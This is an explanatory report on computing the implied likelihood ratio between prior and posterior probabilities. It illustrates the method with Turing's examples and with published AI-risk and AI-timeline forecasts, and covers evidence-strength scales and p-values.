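# Recovering the strength of evidence implied by prior and posterior AI forecasts

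## What the implied likelihood ratio measures

An implied likelihood ratio measures how strong a person must have taken some evidence to be, given the probabilities they assigned to a claim before and after looking at that evidence. People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence sometimes publish both probabilities. They start from a base rate (how often something of the kind has happened before) or a first guess, consider the arguments, and revise it up or down. They rarely state how much the arguments counted for, but a reader can calculate this from the two probabilities and then ask whether the evidence in the forecast is really that strong. At least one long published dispute, over whether the present is the most influential time in history, depends on this calculation.

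### Odds, evidence and bits

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8, which is 0.25, or 1 to 4. A probability of 50% gives odds of 1, and 80% gives odds of 4. The probability equals the odds divided by the odds plus one.

The prior is the probability a person gives a claim before taking a particular body of evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Both terms are relative to that evidence, so the posterior from one round of reading is the prior for the next.

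Alan Turing used causes of death to explain the step from prior to posterior in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a research paper from the Second World War that appeared in a typeset edition in 2015. In his example, one man in five dies of heart failure. Two in three of those men die in bed, compared with one in four men who die of other causes. Turing added that these figures were no doubt hopelessly inaccurate. If a man has died in bed, how likely is it that he died of heart failure?

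In a group of 60 men, 12 die of heart failure, 8 of them in bed, and 48 die of something else, 12 of them in bed. The prior odds on heart failure are 12 to 48, or 1 to 4. Among the 20 who died in bed, the odds are 8 to 12, a probability of 40%. Two-thirds of the men whose hearts failed died in bed, compared with a quarter of the others, so a death in bed is 8/3, or about 2.7, times as probable if the man's heart failed as if it did not. This is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds. A ratio above 1 favours the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means the evidence is irrelevant.

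The general rule takes two lines. Write H for the claim and E for the evidence, and apply Bayes' theorem once to H and once to its negation:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(not-H | E) = P(E | not-H) × P(not-H) / P(E)

Here P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. Heckerman (2013), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates*, divides the first line by the second. The overall probability of the evidence, P(E), drops out, which is convenient because it is often the hardest of these quantities to estimate. What remains is:

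posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and evidence can be measured in bits. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, two bits multiply them by four, and ten bits multiply them by 1,024. Turing extended his example with two more facts about the dead man: his father died of heart failure (a ratio of 2.4 on Turing's invented statistics) and his bedroom was on the ground floor (a ratio of 10). The three ratios multiply to 64, or six bits. The prior odds of 1 to 4 are minus two bits, so the total is plus four bits, or odds of 16 to 1, about 94%. Multiplying the ratios requires the assumption, which Turing stated, that the facts are independent of each other among the men who died of heart failure and also among the men who did not.

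Bits also show when pieces of evidence are equally strong, which changes in percentage points can hide. *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer (Yudkowsky, 2016), describes a person who starts at 50% and receives one bit of evidence five times. The probability rises to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%, so the steps shrink from 17 percentage points to 3 even though each piece of evidence is equally strong. When the starting probability is very low, strong evidence can still leave a claim improbable. In the explainer's example, blood donors, of whom 1 in 100,000 is infected with HIV, take a screening test with a likelihood ratio of about 500. A positive result multiplies the odds of infection by about 500 but leaves them at about 1 to 200.

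### Working backwards from two forecasts

Dividing both sides of the rule by the prior odds gives the quantity in question:

implied likelihood ratio = posterior odds / prior odds

Someone who knew only that Turing's investigator began at 20% and finished at 94% could calculate the overall likelihood ratio of 64 by dividing the final odds of about 16 by the initial odds of 0.25. The three facts behind that ratio would remain unknown, because a single strong piece of evidence could produce the same result, as could strong evidence in favour combined with weaker evidence against.

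*Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (Lund and Iyer, 2022) points out that Bayes' rule requires the ratio of a person's posterior odds to their prior odds to equal that same person's likelihood ratio. Anyone who states three numbers that break this rule is incoherent. The paper also notes that a person may skip the prior, wait until all the information is in, and go straight to a final probability. A forecaster who really means the two numbers as before and after is therefore committed to the implied ratio, even if they never used it in their reasoning.

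*A defense of Columbo* (2010) observes that the likelihood ratio equals the odds a person would hold after seeing the evidence if they had started at even odds. A ratio of 25 would take that person from 50% to 96%.

### Two people who end far apart

Max Harms, who works on AI safety, asked people to argue about ideas and spend less effort on whether someone has the right final probability. A commenter on his post *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* defended that advice with a hypothetical example. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous philosophy blogger, had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI far more capable than humans, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone. The commenter supposed that Yudkowsky began at 80% and Bentham's Bulldog at 0.2%, and that the same evidence took them to 99% and 5%. The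 comment gives only these percentages; the rest of the table is this report's own arithmetic.

| Forecaster in the example | Prior | Prior odds | Posterior | Posterior odds | Implied ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 80% | 4 | 99% | 99 | 24.75 | 4.6 |
| Bentham's Bulldog | 0.2% | 0.0020 | 5% | 0.0526 | 26.3 | 4.7 |

Yudkowsky's forecast rises by 19 percentage points and Bentham's Bulldog's by less than 5, but the implied strength of evidence is almost the same. If they swapped priors, each would reach nearly the other's posterior. Yudkowsky's ratio applied to a prior of 0.2% gives 4.7%, and Bentham's Bulldog's ratio applied to 80% gives 99.1%. Their prior odds differ by a factor of about 2,000 and their posterior odds by a factor of about 1,900, so almost all of their disagreement existed before they considered the evidence.

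Two AI forecasters with the same implied likelihood ratio may still read the same book quite differently. A ratio of 25 could come from two arguments that each multiply the odds by 5, or from one argument that multiplies them by 50 and a counter-argument that halves them.

The numbers are also only illustrative. The real Bentham's Bulldog put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6%. The 99% is Harms's guess about Yudkowsky, and Harms says Yudkowsky does not stand behind it. The two figures also concern different claims, because the 2.6% accounts for a 10% chance that nobody ever builds such an AI, while the 99% is conditional on somebody building one without any breakthrough in making it safe. Neither figure comes with a prior, so nobody could use them to compute an implied ratio for either man.

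When a forecaster gives both a prior and a posterior, the implied likelihood ratio separates what they learned from what they believed beforehand. This matters because the two tend to call for different arguments. According to *The Gauss' Bayes Factor* (2020), opinions about priors can vary widely, but people agree more often on how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis, if they state the conditions clearly. Such agreement is more plausible for deaths in bed than for AI catastrophe, which has no record of past cases to count.

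Readers can also use the ratio to check a forecaster's conclusion. Suppose a forecaster moves from 0.2% to 80%, which implies a ratio of about 2,000, or 11 bits. Suppose too that the only evidence offered is an argument that the forecaster considers three times as likely to look convincing if the claim is true as if it is false. That argument provides 1.6 bits, enough to raise the forecast to only 0.6%. The forecaster has either left out most of the evidence, never believed the stated prior, or updated far too much. Readers can't tell which from the arithmetic, but they can see how large the gap is without using the verbal scales by which statisticians grade evidence as weak or strong.

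### When the disagreement is inside the prior

One reader in the thread did not accept that final probabilities matter so little, and imagined meeting someone who sees a 62% chance of being murdered within the year. The natural response is to mention the murder rate. The defender of likelihoods answered that this works because sane people share a prior about murder, so an odd posterior indicates strong and surprising evidence. He thought people share no such prior about AI.

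The reader then changed the story so that the worried person has had two best friends, one of whom was murdered, and on that basis adopts a *prior* of 50% for being murdered too. The person calls it a prior, but the two sides disagree about how much the friend's death should count as evidence.

Suppose the murder rate is 1 in 20,000 a year and a further scare moves the person from 50% to 62% (own figures and arithmetic). The implied ratio is 1.6, less than one bit, when measured from the stated prior of 50%, so the person looks moderate. It is about 32,600, or 15 bits, when measured from the murder rate. More than 14 of those bits come from the friend's death, which the person had already included in the stated prior.

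The same could be true of the 80% and the 0.2%. Hardly anyone arrives at an 80% chance of human extinction without first weighing some arguments. The reader's example was the analogy between training an AI and natural selection, which the book uses to argue that AI systems will end up with goals their makers did not intend. Two people can both think the analogy is sound while one raises their estimate of the risk slightly and the other raises it a lot. If they made those updates before writing down their priors, comparing their implied ratios won't show the difference.

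The objection is right, but it doesn't invalidate the calculation, because a ratio measures only the change from the stated prior to the stated posterior. When two people report similar ratios but very different priors, it makes sense to keep asking each of them for an earlier prior until they reach a starting point they share or can at least describe. In the thread's example, the 11 bits separating the priors deserve far more attention than the 5 bits each person added later.

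### Where the idea comes from

*J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) traces the odds form of Bayes' theorem to a 1921 paper by Wrinch and Jeffreys, and notes that rearranging it shows that the ratio of posterior to prior odds measures the effect of the data. Turing called the rule the "factor principle" and used it to test possible cipher keys. A single problem might involve thousands of factors, so he added their logarithms instead of multiplying them, using a unit he called the deciban. Ten decibans of evidence multiply the odds by ten, and one bit is about three decibans.

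The reading of the ratio as what someone learned, with the prior taken out, owes most to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950). In *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability"* (2022), Carl Wagner credits Good with the idea that ratios of new to old odds correctly represent what a person learns from new evidence alone. Wagner discusses a puzzle in the work of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who studied experiences that shift a person's probabilities without making anything certain. Two such experiences should lead to the same final probabilities in either order, but if each is described by the probability it leaves behind, the order can change the result. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had explained to Jeffrey in the late 1950s that this happens because a posterior reflects all the evidence a person has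 absorbed, both old and new. Two people who learn the same thing should therefore have the same ratio of new to old odds, though their posteriors will usually differ. Wagner had already defended that view in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (2002).

Jeffrey at one point tried a simpler measure, dividing the new probability by the old one. For small probabilities this nearly matches the ratio of the odds, and 5% over 0.2% is 25. For large probabilities the two measures differ. The other forecaster's 99% over 80% is only 1.24, and a 25-fold increase on 80% would be 2,000%. Wagner points out that a probability already above one half cannot double. In Jeffrey's own published example, after Wagner corrected the arithmetic, the intermediate probabilities added up to 441/437, slightly more than 1. Odds avoid this problem because they have no upper limit. Heckerman gives a more general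 reason to prefer odds. He lists a few properties that any measure of a change in belief should have, including that independent pieces of evidence should produce independent updates, and proves that in a probabilistic setting only the likelihood ratio, or some rescaling of it, has them all.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Good and Jeffrey claimed too much. In his example, the strength of an observation depends on the observer's other beliefs. It is 8 in one case, 1 in two others and about 0.44 in the last, so one person cannot pass the ratio to another as a neutral measure of the evidence. A coin example (own figures) shows how this happens. Suppose a biased coin is one that lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. One person thinks that a biased coin would favour heads in nine cases out of ten, and another thinks the same of tails. The coin lands heads. For the first person,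 a biased coin had an 82% chance of landing heads, against 50% for a fair one, which gives a ratio of 1.64 in favour of bias. For the second, the chance was 18% and the ratio is 0.36. They saw the same toss and may have held the same prior on "biased", but they moved in opposite directions. Many statisticians call this kind of ratio a Bayes factor, where the claim covers several possibilities, each weighted by its own prior probability.

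"AI will cause a catastrophe" is such a claim, since it covers many different scenarios. Dividing by the prior odds removes the effect of how likely the forecaster thought the whole claim was, but the ratio still depends on how they spread that probability over the scenarios. So a reader who recovers a ratio of 25 from someone's forecast should not simply multiply their own odds by 25. Lund and Iyer similarly warn that an expert witness's ratio in court is a new piece of information, and that the listener still has to judge how likely that expert would have been to arrive at it if the claim were false.

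## Calculating the ratio for single probabilities and for arrival dates

Dividing a forecaster's final odds by their starting odds measures evidence only if both forecasts concern the same event and the same deadline. For example, if someone says in 2021 that an event has a 10% chance of happening within 15 years, and in 2026 that it has a 15% chance of happening within 15 years, the deadline is 2036 for the first forecast and 2041 for the second.

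### Odds or percentages

Jeffrey's shortcut of dividing the probabilities themselves does no harm if both are small, but going from 50% to 90% multiplies the probability by only 1.8 and the odds by 9. A formula connects the two measures:

implied likelihood ratio = (posterior / prior) × (1 − prior) / (1 − posterior)

The second fraction measures how much the probability that the claim is false has shrunk. When the forecast for a claim rises from 1% to 3%, the probability that it is false falls only from 99% to 97%, so the fraction is 1.02. When the forecast rises from 50% to 90%, the probability that the claim is false falls from 50% to 10%, so the fraction is 5, and multiplying by the first fraction, 1.8, gives a ratio of 9. The shortcut can fail even when the prior is small, since a rise from 1% to 60% multiplies the probability by 60 but the odds by almost 150.

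### A prior and a forecast from 2021

In 2021 Tom Davidson wrote *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines* for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. He wanted to find the probability a person could assign to AGI by a given year before looking at how AI systems work or what they can do. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began at a meeting in Dartmouth. Since then this person has heard only how much time, labour and computing power have gone into AI research, and that nobody has built AGI yet.

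Davidson treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and each failure as a reason to lower the estimate of that chance. The simplest such method, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of success after n failures at 1/(n + 2). It would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year, which Davidson considers far too high. He starts from 1 in 300, a judgement based partly on the track record of ambitious research goals and transformative technologies. After n failures the chance is 1/(300 + n), so the 64 failures up to 2020 reduce it to 1 in 364, and the next 16 trials give a total chance of about 4% by 2036. He also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total research done so far, or in the computing power used for the largest AI system. These versions give 8% and 15% by 2036, because research and computing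 power are growing fast, so each year contains more trials. Davidson gives each of the three versions an initial weight of 30%, reserves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and adjusts the weights for the failures so far. His central estimates are 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, though other inputs he finds plausible give between 1% and 18% by 2036.

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, listed Davidson's central estimates as 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. After considering several other reports and a survey of AI researchers, Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The table treats AGI and transformative AI as one event, as Karnofsky did when he compared the figures. The odds, ratios and bits are this report's own calculations.

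| Deadline | Davidson's prior | Prior odds | Karnofsky's forecast | Posterior odds | Implied ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | 0.087 | over 10% | over 0.111 | at least 1.3 | at least 0.35 |
| 2060 | 13% | 0.149 | about 50% | 1 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| 2100 | 20% | 0.25 | about two-thirds | 2 | 8 | 3 |

Both sets of figures are five years old and a poor guide to what either man would forecast today. They make a good example because they cover the same three deadlines and both start from the end of 2020, with no AGI.

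The ratio of posterior to prior odds is higher for arrival by 2100 than for arrival by 2060, so the evidence supports arrival by 2100 more strongly. Dividing the probabilities instead gives 3.8 for 2060 and 3.3 for 2100, which wrongly reverses the order.

In a companion piece, *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky asked how good the evidence for a forecast like his would have to be. He offered Davidson's estimates as one possible starting point, called them lower than his own "but not much lower", and concluded that the burden of proof was not enormous. The implied ratios support that conclusion. The largest is 8, or three bits, which is smaller than the ratio in Turing's invented example, where the evidence was that a dead man's bedroom was on the ground floor. If Karnofsky had started from a 0.1% chance of transformative AI by 2100, the same forecast of two-thirds would have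 implied a ratio of about 2,000.

### Why one forecast gives three ratios

Karnofsky's single forecast, made from one body of evidence, gives ratios of 1.3, 6.7 and 8 for AI arriving by 2036, by 2060 and by 2100. The ratios differ because the same evidence can support each claim to a different degree. The claims also overlap, since AI that arrives by 2036 has also arrived by 2060 and by 2100. Multiplying the three ratios together would count the same evidence several times.

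Splitting the future into non-overlapping intervals makes the change easier to see. Davidson's 13% by 2060 includes the 8% by 2036, which leaves 5% for arrival between 2036 and 2060. Karnofsky's 50% leaves 40% for the same period if we treat his "more than 10%" by 2036 as exactly 10%. The last column, calculated for this report, is each interval's new probability divided by its old one.

| Arrival | Davidson's prior | Karnofsky's forecast | Forecast / prior |
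|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2036 | 8% | 10% | 1.25 |
| 2036 to 2060 | 5% | 40% | 8 |
| 2060 to 2100 | 7% | 16.7% | 2.4 |
| Later or never | 80% | 33.3% | 0.42 |

Most of the change is in the second row, where Karnofsky made arrival between 2036 and 2060 eight times as probable as in the prior. That increase came mainly from "later or never", which fell from 80% to about 33%. His probability for the first 15 years barely differs from the prior.

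This table divides probabilities, so the last column needs careful reading. Evans and Tomal (2016), in *Multiple Testing via Relative Belief Ratios*, call each of these quotients a relative belief ratio. It equals the probability of the evidence if the interval is the right one, divided by the overall probability of the evidence:

P(interval | E) / P(interval) = P(E | interval) / P(E)

Because P(E) is the same in every row, dividing one row by another cancels it and leaves an ordinary likelihood ratio between two intervals. For 2036 to 2060 against "later or never", the ratio is 8 divided by 0.42, or about 19. Karnofsky must therefore have considered his evidence about 19 times as probable if transformative AI arrives between 2036 and 2060 as if it arrives after 2100 or never. That is more than four bits of evidence, and a stronger commitment than any of the three deadline ratios. His remark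 about the burden of proof still seems fair, but the burden is heaviest for his claim about the middle of the century.

A single row is harder to judge. Evans and Tomal point out that a relative belief ratio of 20 need not be strong evidence for a value, because other values may have gained even more. They therefore also calculate the total posterior probability of all the values whose ratios are no larger than that of the value being judged. For arrival up to 2036, those are the first row itself and "later or never", which together have 43% of Karnofsky's probability. The other 57% is on periods that gained more. The ratio of 1.25 is above 1, so the evidence favours arrival by 2036, but only weakly. Another reason to compare rows with each other is that the prior limits how large a ratio can be. An interval that starts at 5% cannot become more than 20 times as probable, however strong the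 evidence.

Smaller intervals would show more, but both forecasters must give probabilities for the dates where those intervals begin and end. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to Davidson's method, his prior gives about 6% before 2030 and 11% before 2050. Karnofsky gave no figures for those years, so we cannot tell whether his evidence favoured the 2040s over the 2050s.

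### How the shape of the prior affects the ratio

The interval ratios can be recombined to give the ratio for a deadline. "By 2060" covers the first two intervals, which have a total probability of 13% under Davidson's prior. Of this, 8 points have a relative belief ratio of 1.25 and 5 points have a ratio of 8, so the weighted average is 3.85. The remaining 87% consists of 7 points at 2.4 and 80 points at 0.42, with a weighted average of 0.57. Dividing 3.85 by 0.57 gives 6.7, the figure in the first table.

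The weights in those averages come from the prior, so the ratio for "by 2060" is a Bayes factor and, as with the biased coin, depends on how each person spread their prior. Suppose two other forecasters also start at 13% by 2060 but divide those 13 percentage points differently between the two periods. They agree with Davidson about everything after 2060 and with Karnofsky about how probable the evidence is if arrival falls in each interval. The table shows their resulting forecasts (this report's own figures and arithmetic).

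| Prior up to 2036 | Prior for 2036 to 2060 | Implied ratio for "by 2060" | Posterior for "by 2060" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1% | 3.1 | 32% |
| 8% | 5% | 6.7 | 50% |
| 3% | 10% | 11.2 | 63% |

The forecasters disagreed only about which years before 2060 were likely, and they did so before seeing any evidence. But a reader who saw only the 13% and the three final probabilities would think that the third forecaster had found the evidence more than three times as strong as the first had. This problem affects the ratios between intervals less, because each interval covers a narrower range of possibilities, but it still affects them. For example, "Later or never" combines AGI in 2110 with AGI being impossible, so a forecaster who had started with more weight on impossibility might have a different ratio for that row.

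Evans and Tomal warn that in many problems a statistician can make the ratio arbitrarily large by spreading the prior more and more widely. If a forecaster spreads the probability of AGI's arrival evenly over the next 10,000 years, the 24 years from 2036 to 2060 have a prior of 0.24%. Raising that to Karnofsky's 40% multiplies it by about 167 (own figures and arithmetic), whereas the factor with Davidson's prior was 8. The factor of 167 is correct for the wider prior, but most of it comes from spreading that prior over 10,000 years.

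### Why two medians are not enough

Many forecasters publish only a median, the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. A change in the median shows which way a forecast moved, but not how strong the evidence was. One example is the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. It gives new medians for the Automated Coder, the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030, largely because AI systems had improved at coding faster than they expected.

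Kokotajlo's new median gives a 50% probability of an Automated Coder by mid 2028, so the posterior odds are 1. Calculating the implied ratio for that deadline also requires his earlier probability for mid 2028, but his old median of late 2029 shows only that it was below 50%. If he had expected the same chance of arrival each year from the end of 2025, if it had not yet arrived, his earlier probability would have been about 36% and the implied ratio would be 1.8. If his forecast had been a bell curve centred on late 2029 with a standard deviation of one year, the probability would have been about 8% and the ratio about 11 (own arithmetic). Neither curve is Kokotajlo's actual forecast, but both have the median he gave. If the deadline is late 2029 instead, the old probability is 50% but the new one is unknown.

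Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved his median by about a year and a half, but for the same reason, this does not show that they saw equally strong evidence. The spread of a forecast can also change with its median. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it would probably become slightly more confident if its expected dates stayed the same or came closer, but might become less confident if they moved further away, because the uncertainty would spread over more later years.

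Confusing a median with another kind of date adds further error. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), the project complained that several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, had compared its old modal prediction with its new median. The mode is the most likely date. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the mode usually comes before the median, so this comparison can show a delay even if the forecaster has not changed their mind. The project admitted that it had not made its old medians or its new mode very prominent.

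Some of the change between two forecasts may come from corrections to the model rather than from evidence about AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. Much of the difference came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up AI research before that point. Calculating an implied ratio from the two models' outputs would mean counting this correction as evidence about the world.

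Probabilities for fixed dates are much easier to use. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's latest model, with inputs from the group's Brendan Halstead, gave an Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%, to allow for things the model ignores, including possible bottlenecks and "other unknown unknowns". If the model's output is the prior, the implied ratios are 0.64 for 2030 and about 0.44 for 2035 (own arithmetic). Both ratios reflect the same shift of about 10 percentage points from before January 2030 to after January 2035. The probability of arrival between the two dates stayed at about 20%.

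The August update also changed what the group was forecasting. Its forecasts now assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. Earlier forecasts were unclear about this, and some forecasters were already assuming it. So even with the complete distributions from April and August, a reader could not be sure that both described the same event.

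### Time that passes without AGI

When two forecasts come from different years and AGI has not arrived in between, that is also evidence. The probability the earlier forecast gave to arrival in those years no longer counts toward arrival by any later deadline.

Davidson calculated that if AGI does not arrive by 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6%. He meant this as an adjustment for readers in 2021 who were already sure that AGI was more than five years away, but it also applies to someone who waits until the end of 2025 and sees no AGI. The odds fall from 0.087 to 0.048, so five years without AGI have a likelihood ratio of about 0.55 for "AGI by 2036" (own arithmetic).

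The ratio is easy to explain. If AGI arrives after 2036 or never, it is certain not to have arrived by 2025. If it arrives by 2036, the probability that it has not arrived by 2025 is the share of the original 8% that belongs to the years after 2025. That share is about 55%, or 4.4 points. The other 3.6 points belonged to the five years that passed. Anyone with the old forecast can bring it up to date in the same way:

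updated prior = (old probability by the deadline − old probability by now) / (1 − old probability by now)

For 2036, this is (0.08 − 0.036) / (1 − 0.036), or 4.6%. The probabilities for later deadlines fall by a smaller proportion. The 13% for 2060 becomes a little under 10%, and the 20% for 2100 becomes 17%.

Without this step, a reader can badly misjudge a later forecast. Suppose that in 2021 someone accepted Davidson's 8% probability of AGI by 2036, and at the start of 2026 they still say 8%. Five years without AGI should have lowered their forecast to 4.6%, so they must have seen other evidence with a ratio of about 1.8 to remain at 8%. Dividing the 2026 odds by the 2021 odds gives a ratio of 1, as if they had learned nothing. Both ratios are correct, but the ratio of 1 covers everything that happened between the forecasts, while 1.8 leaves out the absence of AGI. Only the 1.8 should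 be compared with the new arguments or results the person mentions.

The same effect is present in the AI Futures Project's quarterly revisions, but it is small over three months. Kokotajlo's median moved closer even though the first months of 2026 had passed without an Automated Coder, so the evidence about coding had to outweigh slight evidence for a later arrival.

Passing time can also show that AGI is harder to build than people thought. This effect is separate from having fewer years left, and in Davidson's model it is often quite small. In the version where each calendar year is one trial, someone in 1956 would have given AGI by 2036 a probability of about 21% (own arithmetic). By the end of 2020, that probability had fallen to 4.2%, mostly because 64 of the 80 years had passed. If the person had been certain from the start that the chance was 1 in 300 a year, the failures would not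 have changed that estimate, and the probability for the remaining 16 years would have been 5.2%. Only the difference between 5.2% and 4.2% comes from the failures lowering the estimated yearly chance. For this reason, Davidson rejects the argument that decades of failure make AGI very unlikely in the near future.

If AGI has not arrived by a given date, people who expected it early should change their minds more than people who expected it late. In an example from Davidson, AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2020 under one theory and a 1% chance under another. The probability of no AGI by 2020 is therefore 20% under the first theory and 99% under the second, so its absence favours the second by a ratio of about 5 to 1. Someone who began with equal confidence in both theories should now give the first a probability of about 17%.

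The effect of waiting also depends on how firmly people held their original estimate. Epoch AI compares two forecasters who both start with a 1 in 100 chance of AGI per year and then see 100 years without it. One had little confidence in the estimate and lowers it to 1 in 200. The other held it as firmly as if they had seen ten successes in a thousand trials, and lowers it only to 1 in 110. Their first-year probabilities were the same, so a reader who wants to separate the effect of waiting from the effect of other evidence also needs each forecaster's old probabilities for later dates.

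## Comparing the implied ratio with the evidence cited

To judge whether a forecaster's evidence is as strong as the forecasts imply, a reader has to estimate its strength without using the final forecast and then compare that estimate with the implied ratio.

The reader starts by listing the evidence the forecaster names, leaving out anything the stated prior already includes. The reader then estimates a likelihood ratio for each item and multiplies the ratios together to get the cited likelihood ratio. From the second item onwards, both probabilities in the ratio have to take the earlier items as given. For two items, E1 and E2, the calculation is:

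cited ratio = P(E1 | H) / P(E1 | not-H) × P(E2 | H and E1) / P(E2 | not-H and E1)

### An example with three benchmark results

Suppose a forecaster raised the probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 10% to 75% after AI systems did unexpectedly well on three benchmarks, in mathematics, programming and science (the figures in this example are illustrative). The odds went from 1/9 to 3, so the implied ratio is 27. A reader thinks that each result had a 60% chance of happening if transformative AI arrives by 2040 and a 20% chance if it does not. Each result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the three ratios multiply to 27, which seems to match the forecast exactly.

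As in Turing's example, the multiplication requires the results to be independent whether the claim is true or false. Benchmark results rarely are, because one improvement in training can raise many scores at once. Suppose the shared cause is a new training method. If the method works, each of the three results has a 90% chance of happening, and if it does not, each has a 10% chance. The reader thinks the method had a 62.5% chance of working if transformative AI arrives by 2040, and a 12.5% chance otherwise. Any one result still has an overall chance of 60% or 20%, so it is still worth 3 to 1 by itself. But the chance of getting all three is now:

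if the claim is true: 0.625 × 0.9³ + 0.375 × 0.1³ = 45.6%

if the claim is false: 0.125 × 0.9³ + 0.875 × 0.1³ = 9.2%

The ratio is 5, which raises the forecast from 10% to only 36%. Taking the results one at a time shows why the ratio is 5 rather than 27.

| Result | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the claim is false | Ratio | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60% | 20% | 3 | 3 |
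| Programming, given mathematics | 85% | 55% | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Science, given both | 89% | 84% | 1.07 | 5.0 |

After the first result, the reader already suspects that the method works and so expects the other two results whether or not the claim is true. Ten more benchmarks would hardly help, because they could only confirm that the method works, which is just five times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false.

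A shared cause can also make the evidence stronger. Suppose that the method can work only if transformative AI arrives by 2040, and that otherwise the three results are independent, each with a 20% chance. The chance of all three is then 45.6% if the claim is true and 0.8% if it is false, a ratio of 57. The ratio therefore depends on how the results are connected in both cases.

### Scales for the strength of evidence

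The statistician Harold Jeffreys graded evidence by the size of the likelihood ratio. He considered evidence with a ratio below about 3.2 worth only a bare mention. He called it "substantial" from there to 10, "strong" up to 32, "very strong" up to 100, and "decisive" above 100. In 1995, Kass and Raftery removed one of the grades and raised the thresholds for strong and very strong evidence (Taboga 2021, *Jeffreys' scale*). *A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors* (Dudbridge 2022) compares several such scales. The table applies three of them to the two ratios from the example and to the ratio of 8 implied by Karnofsky's forecast for transformative AI by 2100.

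| Ratio | Jeffreys | Kass and Raftery | Goodman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | substantial | positive | weak |
| 8 | substantial | positive | moderate |
| 27 | strong | strong | very strong |

Dudbridge explains that the scales differ because each author relied on personal experience. He proposes a unit of evidence to replace the adjectives. A given ratio changes a probability most when the probability is near 50%, and this effect falls off most sharply at about 21% and 79%. One unit is the ratio that raises a probability from 50% to 79%, which is 3.73. Two units (13.9) raise it from 50% to 93%, and three units (52) to 98%. He suggests treating ratios within a factor of 4 of each other as roughly equal evidence. This tolerance is sensible for AI forecasts because most of their likelihoods are guesses. An implied ratio of 8 would be close enough to a cited ratio of 5, but an implied ratio of 27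 would not.

Some statisticians doubt that any universal scale of evidence can work. *How to Measure Evidence and Its Strength* (2023) finds no good argument for Jeffreys's thresholds and says that equal Bayes factors from very different problems need not be equally strong evidence. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) gives an example of evidence that makes a claim 1,000 times as probable, far into the "decisive" range, but considers that evidence very weak.

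Similarly, the blood donors' HIV test has a ratio of about 500, which is "decisive" on Jeffreys's scale, yet a donor who tests positive is probably not infected.

*Is the Jeffreys' scale a reliable tool for Bayesian model comparison* (2012) found that the scale's fixed thresholds can also lead to errors in cosmology. In one test, a researcher using the scale would have rejected the true model in favour of a simple polynomial. In another, the researcher would have kept a model with 14 parameters that should have been clearly rejected in favour of one with 4. The paper attributes these errors to the thresholds rather than to the Bayes factor itself.

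A forecaster may cite a published experiment that reports a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Many fields call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. In *Redefine statistical significance*, Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017) estimate that a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of only about 2.5 to 3.4, far below the 20 to 1 that a reader might infer from a probability of one in twenty.

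The upper figure can be calculated from the p-value. In a common type of test, a p-value of 0.05 means the observed effect is 1.96 standard errors from zero. The hypothesis that fits this result best is that the true effect equals the observed one, which makes the result e^(1.96²/2), or 6.8, times as probable as the hypothesis of no effect does. But if the researchers would have accepted an effect in either direction, half of their hypothesis's probability is assigned to effects in the opposite direction, and the ratio falls to 3.4. Every other hypothesis that treats the two directions equally gives a lower ratio. A p-value of 0.005 corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 14 to 26.

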